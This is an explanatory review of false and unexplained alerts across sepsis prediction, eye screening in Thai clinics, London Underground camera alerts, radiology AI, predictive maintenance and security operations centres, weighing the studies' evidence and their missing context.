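Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signs occur independently in patients with the same condition. But fever and raised inflammatory markers often occur together, so the calculator may count much of the same evidence twice. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection. If the bleeding patient's notes mention vomited blood but nothing that suggests an infection, the system does not raise an alert.

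Shashikumar and colleagues first tested the system on records from late 2023, then ran it live in two emergency departments from May to mid-June 2024 without showing staff the alerts. The live test included 754 visits, 139 of them with sepsis. It also included a simpler version of the system, which used the notes to calculate the likelihood of sepsis but did not compare sepsis with other illnesses.

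| Version, live test | Hit rate | PPV | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| With notes, sepsis only | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| With notes, 19 conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

For 20 patients, the full system would reduce false alarms from about one every hour and a half to one every six hours, with no loss in the hit rate. Results were similar on the 2023 records, where the PPV rose from 22.6% to 52.9% and false alarms fell from 0.037 to 0.0087 per patient-hour, while the hit rate went from 72.9% to 72.1%. Asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much less well on the same records, with a hit rate of 34% and a PPV of 35%.

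The improvement is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because the study used different standards for true and false alerts. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as true if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions. For a patient without sepsis, an alert counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first, so one that ranked it third would have interrupted a nurse unnecessarily without counting as a false alarm. The sepsis-only version doesn't rank conditions, so this rule should not have affected it. Its reduction in false alarms, about 40% compared with 75% for the full system, is the safer estimate of what the notes contributed.

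The study included only patients whose score exceeded 0.5 at least once. This did not change the PPV, since the excluded patients would not have set off an alert, but the hit rate leaves out any patient with sepsis whose score never exceeded 0.5. There would be fewer false alarms per patient-hour in an ordinary emergency department, where many patients never exceed that score.

Two doctors reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alerts and agreed that 31 of them (62%) had a suspicion of bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues later say these patients had bacterial infections, which is a stronger claim than the review supports. Both reviewers were also authors on the study. In the uncertain range, the system issued an alert only if the language model found a suspicion of infection, so it isn't surprising that many of the charts contained one.

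This requirement also brings back a problem from Epic's version 1. If the notes mention a suspected infection, the doctor who wrote them has probably already thought of it. The alert could still be useful, because the study covered only patients who had not yet received antibiotics, and a doctor may suspect an infection without realising that it is turning into sepsis. But nobody saw the alerts, so the study cannot show whether they would have changed treatment or made nurses trust them more.

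### Whether the alerts saved lives

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, summarises the main evidence on deaths among TREWS patients, which is Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. According to the review, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. This relative reduction of 18.7% implies death rates of about 17.6% without confirmation in that time and 14.3% with it.

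The study did not randomize which alerts clinicians confirmed, although Mirugwe's commentary calls it a trial. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts on patients who were severely ill in other ways, and such patients are more likely to die regardless of how anyone responds to the alert. Adjustment can correct for differences that appear in the record but not for what doctors noticed at the bedside and never wrote down, so the study also has a context gap.

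The same problem affects the evidence on treatment. Henry, Adams and colleagues found that patients with sepsis had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician promptly confirmed the alert. But a clinician who confirms sepsis already believes the patient has it and would likely order antibiotics anyway. The study also compared only patients who had an alert, so it cannot show how many would have received antibiotics or survived without TREWS.

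Shashikumar and colleagues cite a 17% relative reduction in deaths from sepsis after UCSD introduced the original COMPOSER, without the language model, in two emergency departments. The figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, and UCSD introduced COMPOSER as part of a wider effort to improve care. As the 2026 review points out, such comparisons cannot separate the effect of an algorithm from the effects of other changes at the hospital.

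Both reductions are close to the average for sepsis alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alert systems. If better inputs were the main reason for the benefit, TREWS and COMPOSER might have beaten that average. The similarity is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the studies compared different patients in different ways and may share the same biases.

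*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a randomised trial of a different machine-learning alert at one centre in Thailand, which assigned groups of patients to the alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. By three hours, the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. This makes it more plausible that alerts speed up treatment, but the gain is modest and does not show that TREWS or COMPOSER prevented deaths.

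Independent evaluation matters here because Epic's version 1 looked much better in the company's own analysis than in Michigan's. Henry, her colleague Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to income from Bayesian Health, which Saria founded and which licenses the technology. UCSD researchers likewise tested systems they had built, COMPOSER and its extension. Singla and colleagues reviewed eight studies of real-time sepsis models, including the 2021 COMPOSER study, and rated the risk of bias as moderate in seven and high in one. They conclude that hospitals still need prospective tests and evidence of consistent benefit to patients.

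### Inputs, workflow or support

Mirugwe accepts that no single cause explains why TREWS did better than Epic's model, but gives much of the credit to clinicians' involvement in its design. The interviews partly support this, since clinicians valued contact with developers and being able to verify alerts. But TREWS also had a higher PPV, left out antibiotics and sent each clinician few alerts. Any of these could have raised the response rate, and none of the studies tested them separately.

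The COMPOSER extension gives the clearest evidence about inputs because the researchers ran it on the same patients with and without notes. The notes seem to have removed a substantial share of false alarms, even allowing for the uneven scoring. A similar test of workflow would give every ward the same TREWS alerts but randomly assign some wards to see them as an icon and others as a pop-up.

The effect of institutional support is harder to isolate. Each hospital in the TREWS study had training sessions, clinicians who promoted the system to colleagues, and a technical team that monitored its use and sent weekly summaries by email. At a hospital that installed the same software without this support, clinicians might answer fewer than nine out of ten alerts.

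## Local conditions: eye screening in Thai clinics and camera alerts in a London station

Sepsis alerts use measurements that hospital staff mostly take anyway, but eye screening needs a photograph, taken in whatever room, light and time the clinic has. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Google developed a deep-learning system that looks for this damage in photographs, and researchers began testing it in Thai clinics in late 2018. It did about as well as specialists overall, but many of the clinics' photographs were not clear enough for it to use.

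### Screening before the system

Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients. Nurses therefore photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that most nurses said they could recognise a diseased eye but could not judge how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the answers usually took another week or two. The whole process could take up to 10 weeks, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's system could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes.

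The nurses hoped to improve their own readings by comparing them with the system's. Several also wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues.

In laboratory tests, the system identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy. Google also had evidence from Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. But the test included only images clear enough to grade, so it did not measure how often clinics would fail to produce such images.

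### Photographs the system rejected

Over eight months, Beede's team observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that lighting differed between clinics and affected image quality. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs.

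This caution had a medical reason, since a blur or dark patch can hide damage to the retina. COMPOSER, the sepsis model at UCSD, also makes no prediction when a case is too unusual. But in the Thai clinics, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients come for screening and 100 of them have the disease. The system rejects the photographs of 200 patients, at the same rate for sick and healthy people. All 200 have to travel to a specialist, although 180 of them are healthy. Of the 800 patients whose photographs the system accepts, 720 are healthy, and a false alarm rate of 5% sends 36 of them to a specialist too. Rejections therefore cause five times as many unnecessary trips as false alarms do, but a test on gradable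 images would not count any of those 180 trips.

Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a rejected photograph showed no disease. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs until the system would accept them. Nurses also had to wait for results, because the system sent each image over the internet for analysis and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in the first two hours.

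The nurses' efforts to get a photograph accepted differ from the cry-wolf effect, since the nurses kept using the system and tried to work around its limits. The study relied on observation and interviews, so it describes the extra work well but doesn't measure how much trust changed. Its criticisms are credible partly because Google's own researchers made them. The researchers also saw benefits, since nurses could identify patients with the disease immediately and refer them sooner. Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

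During the study, the team changed the rule for rejected photographs so that eye specialists reviewed them together with the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary trips, missed work and anxiety, but does not give numbers. The specialists who now made the decision had more context than the system, but the change also gave them back some of the work the system was supposed to take off them. The team considered training nurses to judge borderline cases themselves, which would save specialists' time, and adapting the model to cope with imperfect images.

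### Later results and wider use

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*, report on the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system gave its result during the visit, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The researchers then compared both with the judgement of a separate group of retina specialists. The results for sight-threatening disease were:

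| | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| False alarm rate | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system missed fewer cases than the specialists and raised about as many false alarms. Its PPV was far above that of the sepsis alerts, but the exact figure is doubtful because it and the published share of negative results that were correct cannot both describe the same group of patients. With the system's hit and false alarm rates, a PPV of 79% implies that about 16% of patients had sight-threatening disease, while the published 95.5% of negative results that were correct implies about 34%.

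These results appeared two years after the interviews, but the two studies overlapped, so the results do not show that the clinics' problems had gone away. The accuracy study ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and led to referrals for 31.5% of patients. That figure combines suspected disease, low vision and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people had to travel because of a poor photograph. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues conclude that large screening programmes must take working conditions into account.

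The programme has since moved from research to wider use. In 2024 Google announced partnerships with Perceptra, Forus Health and AuroLab, which aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Perceptra's share is about 1 million screenings in Thailand, at no out-of-pocket cost to patients (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*). Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report that Google and its partners had provided more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026, and that patients can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes.

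The number of screenings does not show how many photographs the system still rejects or what happens to the patients whose photographs are rejected, but a check after deployment could. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) evaluated the system at Aravind Eye Hospital using a sample of about 1% of photographs. A similar check in Thai clinics would need to include the rejected photographs and record whether each referral was necessary.

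### Cameras at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tested camera alerts at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. Software analysed live images from the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old, and sent alerts to supervisors on a computer or iPad. TfL's *Smart Stations*, the official review of the trial, describes the alerts and how staff used them.

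TfL chose a station with many passengers and few staff. It considered 77 uses for the cameras and settled on 11. Among other things, the software was meant to detect people on the track, people who had fallen, weapons, litter, fare evasion, and wheelchair users, as the station had no lift. It also looked for behaviour that might come before a suicide attempt, such as sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes. TfL spent many days acting out incidents at the station to train and test the software, so some of the training data came from the place where it would run.

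The software generated more than 44,000 alerts during the trial. About 25,000 were for later analysis only, and just over 19,000 went to supervisors in real time, or about 55 a day. These figures do not show how many alerts were false. TfL's totals are approximate and include alerts from the simulations. The review also gives more than 26,000 alerts for fare evasion alone, which supervisors did not receive, and this exceeds the 25,000 total for later analysis.

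| What the software looked for | Alerts | Common unwanted cause | TfL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People entering closed areas | Over 7,000 | Drivers leaving trains that ended their journey there | Stopped monitoring one gate |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | Ordinary bikes and children's scooters | Switched the alert off |
| Litter | Not given | Newspapers and paper cups | Switched the alert off |
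| Fare evasion | Over 26,000, for analysis only | Children following parents through the gates | Excluded people shorter than the gate |

The alerts about drivers came from a context gap that staff could have closed. Some trains end their journey at Willesden Green, and the driver then passes through a gate at the end of the platform. The software correctly detected a person there every time. TfL had held design workshops and reviewed each use with station staff, but according to the review, the team had not recognised how often drivers used the gate. Staff may have thought it too ordinary to mention.

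Fare evasion alerts rose sharply when children were travelling to and from school, because the software counted a child who followed a parent closely through the gate as a fare evader. TfL corrected this by excluding anyone shorter than the gate. Height is a reasonable proxy for age, which the cameras cannot measure, but the rule can also exclude some real fare evasion, and the review does not report a check for missed cases. The errors distorted TfL's statistics but did not interrupt supervisors, because TfL and the unions had agreed not to send staff fare evasion alerts, which might have led to confrontations with passengers.

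Supervisors received the bike alerts, but the software could not distinguish an unfolded folding bike from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. TfL switched off the bike and e-scooter alerts after months of complaints and testing. The software was very good at finding newspapers and cups, but the station already had a regular cleaning schedule, so staff did not need to act on the litter alerts and found them annoying. Night-shift supervisors asked TfL to turn off every alert while the station was closed, except the one for people on the track, because they knew who was working there.

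### How supervisors responded

Supervisors could mark an alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. These choices correspond to true, nuisance and false alerts. TfL reports that staff acknowledged more than 60% of alerts and marked only 1% as invalid.

The 1% figure probably underestimates false alerts. One per cent of 19,000 is 190, but the bike and scooter detectors alone produced 644 alerts, and TfL says many of those were false. Supervisors may have ignored many of the false alerts or marked them as needing no action. The 1% also excludes nuisance alerts, such as those about drivers and litter, and TfL does not publish how many alerts staff marked as needing no action.

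Staff acknowledged 63% of alerts about crime and antisocial behaviour, but only 36% of the more than 4,500 safeguarding alerts. TfL had designed some of the safeguarding alerts around behaviour seen before suicide attempts. About nine in ten were for people who had sat on a bench for a long time or stood beyond the yellow line near the platform edge, most of whom were probably just waiting for a train. As with the sepsis alerts, though, staff may have acted on an alert without acknowledging it. More than 300 alerts led to announcements asking passengers to stand back.

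Supervisors acknowledged fewer alerts in the later months of the trial. The decline is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but there are other explanations. Use of the system was voluntary, some supervisors moved between stations and forgot their login details, and a few never wanted to use it. TfL did not measure trust or compare how supervisors responded to true and unwanted alerts.

Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL then had the software automatically acknowledge any alert left unanswered for an hour. This improved the average without making anyone respond sooner. For any future version, the review recommends making the system essential equipment and ensuring that staff acknowledge every alert. Requiring a response is easier to justify when the alert is about a person on the track than a person on a bench, and a supervisor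 who has to clear 55 alerts a day may start acknowledging them without looking.

The software did detect several passengers who had fallen and needed help, as well as people on the track. The trial had no comparison period, so it is unclear how many of these incidents staff would have missed without the software. Time Out's *TfL could start using AI to keep Londoners safe on tube platforms* (2025) reports that TfL planned to test AI again in 2025, this time to improve safety at the platform edge.

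### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

To test weapon detection at Willesden Green, a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete through the closed station. The trial produced six weapon alerts but no reported weapon incidents, so it could not show how the detector would perform in a real incident. It also did not establish what would happen if the software mistook a harmless object for a gun.

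In October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a student holding a crisp packet. Security staff checked the images and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. But the principal later explained in a letter to families that she had also reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers arrived and handcuffed the student.

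The cross-check was quick and correct, but it did not control the response because the report to the police had taken a separate route from the cancellation. A school that uses such software needs to make sure a correction reaches everyone who heard about the alert, and that somebody has the authority to call off the police.

### A legal duty to consider the setting

Under Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk AI systems must use training, validation and testing data that take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. For an eye-screening system, this could mean including photographs taken in dimly lit clinics.

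The article would have helped less at Willesden Green, where TfL collected data at the station itself but overlooked the drivers. Better data also could not have made the cancellation in Baltimore County reach the police. None of these places is in the EU, but European rules can have effects elsewhere. Google's eye-screening system had a CE mark, the European sign of conformity for products, and *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that this clearance also covered Thailand.

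Article 10(4) was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need independent safety assessment, including many medical devices.

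## Informal expert knowledge in radiology and machine maintenance

Data from the right place can still leave out what the staff there know, as TfL found with the train drivers at Willesden Green. Radiologists and maintenance technicians have far more of this informal knowledge, which takes years to acquire. Developers usually try to capture it from the records these experts produce, such as diagnoses and work orders.

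### Why expertise stays out of the data

Suppose a radiologist sees two dense patches on a mammogram. She opens last year's image, finds the first patch there at the same size, and reports it as benign. The second patch looks wrong to her, although she can't say exactly why, so she reports it as suspicious and asks for a biopsy. If a developer trains a model on the new image and these two conclusions, the model gets neither the comparison with last year's image nor her reason for suspecting the second patch.

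The developer could supply the comparison by adding the old image. The reason for the radiologist's suspicion is harder to supply because she could not write it down even if asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on his account, in which people learn tacit knowledge through experience and it is tied to their senses.

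A model can sometimes learn experts' tacit knowledge from data. Older expert systems needed people to state the rules they followed, and people often could not. A neural network instead learns patterns that connect images to outcomes, so it may pick up a feature that troubles a radiologist without anyone describing it. But this only works if the image contains that feature and the label is right. For example, a network trained only on single mammograms, however many, would not learn to compare this year's with last year's.

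### Five radiology tools at one hospital

In 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital as it decided whether to adopt five image-reading tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. The 23 managers in the study were themselves radiologists, and most still read images daily or weekly.

Developers train and test AI tools against "ground truth", the labels they treat as correct answers. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) points out that the term ordinarily means something known from objective evidence. In radiology, however, the label is often another radiologist's opinion.

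| Tool | Published score | Source of the labels | After the hospital's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, then revised by a specialist | Explored further |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.99 | Average of three children's radiologists | Explored further |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Explored further |
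| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Undecided |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Undecided |

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the labels. The managers were satisfied with these scores and tried each tool on the hospital's own cases, comparing the results with labels from its radiologists. All five tools did worse than the managers expected. One manager called the tumour outlines "atrocious" because they included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues give no figures for these results, so it is unclear how far accuracy fell.

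When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the tools had less information than a radiologist would use. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images, without the patient's clinical details. The developers of the tumour tool had used clean, research-quality scans. Hospitals use different reference atlases for bone age, so the bone-age tool may have followed a different standard from the local radiologists.

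In the study behind the mammogram tool, the developers withheld earlier images from the radiologists who read the cases, so that people and software would judge the same material. Lebovitz and colleagues say that a radiologist who did not look at earlier images in practice would be committing malpractice. They write that the radiologists in the study produced the ground truth, but they also list biopsies as the tool's ground truth. If the labels came from biopsies, the missing images would have made the comparison unfair rather than affecting the labels. The tool's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the radiologists', and part of that lead may have come from withholding the earlier images.

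Lebovitz and colleagues call the conclusions in the labels "know-what" and the practice by which experts reach them "know-how". They argue that developers test tools on know-what alone, whereas radiologists judge one another largely by know-how, such as whether a colleague checked the earlier images. This argument explains the disappointing results of the two breast tools less well than those of the others, because the breast tools' labels came largely from biopsies, which are much firmer evidence than an opinion. Missing inputs were probably at least as important as weak labels.

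The hospital's tests also relied on opinion. For most of the breast cases, the standard was one radiologist's judgement, and one manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologist had each been wrong many times. Research cited by Lebovitz and colleagues finds diagnostic errors in 10% to 20% of cases. The gap between published and local results therefore reflects the tools' mistakes, the radiologists' mistakes and differences between standards, and the study can't separate them.

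The managers based their decisions mainly on the consequences of a mistake. They kept the tumour tool because almost anything would be better than their current way of measuring tumours. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so they could tolerate some false alerts. They also changed its label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients it moved up the queue. Some alerts about enlarged hearts would have been correct but not urgent at this hospital, and the staff could adjust for this themselves because they knew which findings needed a quick response.

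### How a maintenance model raises a false alert

Maintenance technicians can often confirm a fault by opening the machine, an advantage they have over most radiologists. Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to forecast failures so that technicians can replace parts before they break. Because failures are rare, many systems learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it.

Engineers choose a period when the machine was healthy. They use sensor data from that period to calculate condition indicators, statistics that tend to change with particular kinds of damage. The model learns the normal range of these indicators, then scores how far each new reading departs from it. If the score passes a limit, the software raises an alert. *Fault detection in operating helicopter drivetrain components* (2018) develops a score of this kind. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration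 Health Monitoring Data* (2012), from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, covers an in-service evaluation of anomaly detection on helicopters.

In an invented example, a model learns how warm a pump's bearing gets at loads between 50% and 80% of capacity. It expects 40°C plus 0.2°C for each percentage point of load, and is typically off by 1°C. The score is:

score = |measured temperature − expected temperature| / typical error

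The software raises an alert when the score is above 3.

| Situation | Load | Expected | Measured | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 70% | 54°C | 54.5°C | 0.5 |
| Worn bearing | 70% | 54°C | 59°C | 5 |
| Fresh grease after a repair | 70% | 54°C | 59°C | 5 |
| New sensor that reads 4°C too high | 70% | 54°C | 58°C | 4 |
| First run at full load | 100% | 60°C | 65°C | 5 |

A monitoring system may raise an alert for a worn bearing, a freshly greased one, a newly fitted sensor or a heavier load, but only the worn bearing needs a repair. The technician who greased the bearing or fitted the sensor could explain the alert at once, and so could the operator who increased the load. Raising the alert limit would not help, because the worn bearing and the freshly greased one have the same score.

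Replacing a sensor can also hide a fault. If the new sensor read 4°C too low, the worn bearing would appear to be at 55°C and score only 1. Retraining the model after every repair would correct for the new sensor, but the model would also learn to treat any fault the repair left behind as normal.

*Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by the Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes alerts for a valve that controls cooling air on the 737 MAX. The usual fault was a torn seal, and the alerts detected the early signs of a tear. The supplier then changed the valve to prevent most of these failures, which made the alerts obsolete on modified aircraft. The changeover has already taken years. Boeing is suppressing the alerts for airlines that have reported making the change, so an airline that has made it without telling Boeing may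 still get them.

Such facts rarely appear in the data that researchers share. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of 135 public industrial datasets in a catalogue included work orders or other operational context. Companies hold more than they publish, but a researcher who trains a model on public data usually can't tell whether a jump in temperature followed a repair.

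### What is known about technicians' responses

There are few published figures on how many maintenance alerts are false or how many alerts technicians act on. Sindewald and colleagues warn that keeping obsolete alerts can cause fatigue and distrust, but their paper presents a framework and gives no rates. Safran, a French aerospace company, says it tested its service on more than 600,000 flights, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft* notes that the announcement gave no figures for reductions in delays or downtime. The headline of Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* shows that the industry recognises the problem, but not how common it is.

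The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that the US military services had made limited progress until recently. According to Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022), the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, and GAO blamed this partly on little support among maintenance staff.

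This is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* also lists workforce culture, limited funding, and problems with data and algorithms. It reports that the Pentagon had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system. Many technicians may therefore have been sceptical before they received enough alerts to judge them.

Even good figures on use would be hard to interpret. Boeing's framework tracks how many alerts it sends per flight and how many of them airlines act on. If airlines act on four alerts in ten, the other six may have been false, or the airlines may have had no spare parts in stock. Sindewald and colleagues recommend checking for parts shortages and gaps in the data before concluding that the alert was wrong.

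### Asking experts and reading their logs

The most direct way to capture experts' knowledge is to ask them for it. Before Boeing's data scientists build an alert, engineers summarise what normal operation looks like, how to recognise the failure, and how accurate the alert must be to justify its cost. This works for facts that experts can state and think to mention, but it takes time. Patel and colleagues worked with reliability engineers for 18 months to write 141 test questions about data-centre cooling equipment.

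Interviews work best for things that stay the same, such as which gate the drivers use, and are much less useful for recent events such as last Tuesday's sensor replacement, which a maintenance log may record. A system could check the log whenever it raises an alert and show the technician any recent work on that machine. In the pump example, this would explain the alerts after the greasing and the sensor replacement, but not the one at full load, which would need production records or training data from higher loads. A log entry such as "bearing serviced" is enough to prompt a question, but to correct the reading, the software would need an entry such as "sensor replaced, reads 4°C high".

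Logs are often free text, which is one reason developers have turned to language models. AssetOpsBench, from IBM, tests whether language-model agents can answer maintenance questions by fetching sensor data, failure records and work orders. Its records include 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. Two smaller models did well on sensor questions but completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks. That is a serious weakness when a recent repair explains an alert. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

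One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use for the next week. The chiller's power readings were zero for the previous week, so the expected answer is that it was off and a forecast is impossible. This is a sensible inference, but a broken meter could also read zero. A technician who had walked past the machine that week would know whether it had been running.

Patel and colleagues found that in about 10% of cases, agents failed to request information they needed, so the researchers let specialist agents query the agent in charge. Task completion by the model they tested, Llama 4 Maverick, rose from 59% to 66%. The gain came from passing on information the system already had, because the agents were querying other software. The result doesn't show how much they would gain from asking a technician.

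The format of the records also affects the results. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, put the IBM records into a knowledge graph, a database that stores machines, sensors and events along with the links between them. Instead of searching and counting the records itself, the language model wrote a query and the database returned the answer. On 139 of the questions, GPT-4's success rate rose from 65% to 82–83%. Their company makes the database software, so an independent test would be useful.

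A further test used 88 questions about types of equipment missing from the graph. The language model described how such equipment usually fails, and the system stored these descriptions, labeled as model-generated. The system then answered 82% of the questions. This method fills gaps in general engineering knowledge. Without local records, a language model can list the common faults of an electric motor, but it cannot work out that someone moved a particular motor's sensor last week. The label is important because technicians who later read the stored facts need to know that this information did not come from the plant.

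### Feedback on each alert

Feedback can capture facts that nobody thought to mention in an interview or write in a log. The technician marks an alert as true or false, perhaps with a reason, and developers use the answers to retrain the model. In the pump example, a few notes about fresh grease would reveal the pattern.

One objection is that the labels will include the technicians' mistakes. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are true. Technicians inspect 40 machines and find 14 faults. They dismiss the other 60 alerts without inspection, although six are true. The records now show a PPV of 14% instead of 20%. Worse, a model retrained on these records learns to treat six real faults as normal, so it may stop raising alerts for similar ones. Nobody would then inspect those machines, and the mistake could persist until one broke down.

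A plant can reduce this problem by recording "not inspected" separately from "no fault found", and by inspecting a random sample of the dismissed alerts. Examining a removed part gives much firmer evidence than a technician's first impression, as a biopsy does in radiology. Boeing's approach would miss some such errors, because Boeing looks closely only at the alerts that airlines use least. An alert that led airlines to routinely replace healthy parts would appear successful.

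Averaging several experts' ratings can also make them more reliable. When a panel of experts rated how realistic 25 of the AssetOpsBench questions were, the reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while that of the panel's average was 0.88. But experts who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other, so averaging cannot replace an inspection. Asking about specific facts may help too. In a separate exercise, experts agreed much more closely on whether an agent had retrieved the right data, so asking whether a seal was torn is likely to produce better labels than asking whether an alert was useful.

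### Why staff may not share what they know

Experts may also have good reasons to keep their knowledge to themselves. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research on engineers who kept their status partly because their drawings left out information needed to build the product, so people still had to come to them for help. A technician who alone can explain a machine's odd behaviour is in a similar position, because writing the explanation down makes that technician easier to replace.

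This fear is sometimes justified. Lebovitz and colleagues describe a study by Pachidi and others of sales staff whose employer introduced a predictive tool. The staff kept working from their own experience and used the tool only for show. This use still produced data that trained the model and made it look successful, and the company eventually laid off the entire sales team. This was one company, and selling is very different from repairing pumps, but the case shows how an employer can end up with both poor labels and fewer people who could correct them.

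An employer that wants honest feedback therefore has to make it safe for staff to give. It could agree with them not to use their answers to judge individuals or cut jobs, and pay for the time that good explanations take. None of these studies tested whether such promises improve the labels. Without such promises, however, a technician who expects to be worse off for explaining an alert may click "false" and give no explanation.

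## Security analysts and alerts that are correct but harmless

A security operations centre (SOC) monitors an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion. Like maintenance technicians, its analysts receive many alerts that somebody elsewhere in the organisation could explain immediately. Often the software has correctly detected what its rule describes, but the activity is a colleague's ordinary work.

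### From detection to closure

Some organisations staff their own security operations centre, and others hire a company that monitors many customers. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe three tiers of analysts in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. The first tier sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates the serious ones, and the third looks for intrusions that may not have raised an alert.

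The alerts come from monitoring tools on the network and on individual machines. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the alerts and activity logs, converts them to a common format, combines related alerts and ranks them. An analyst then decides whether to close each alert or pass it on.

In an invented example, one machine on a company's network contacts 600 others within five minutes at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. A rule flags any machine that contacts more than 100 others in that time, because an intruder might do the same. The alert joins the queue, and a first-tier analyst opens it. The cause is an administrator's weekly scan for out-of-date software, but the alert contains nothing about that. The analyst could find out from several records:

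| Record | What it would show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | The machine is a scanner that belongs to the IT department | Somebody else may be using it |
| Change calendar | IT planned a scan of these 600 machines for this hour | The entry may be out of date |
| Login records | The usual account started the job | Somebody may have stolen its password |
| The scanner's own log | The job's start time and the machines it contacted | The log may be incomplete |
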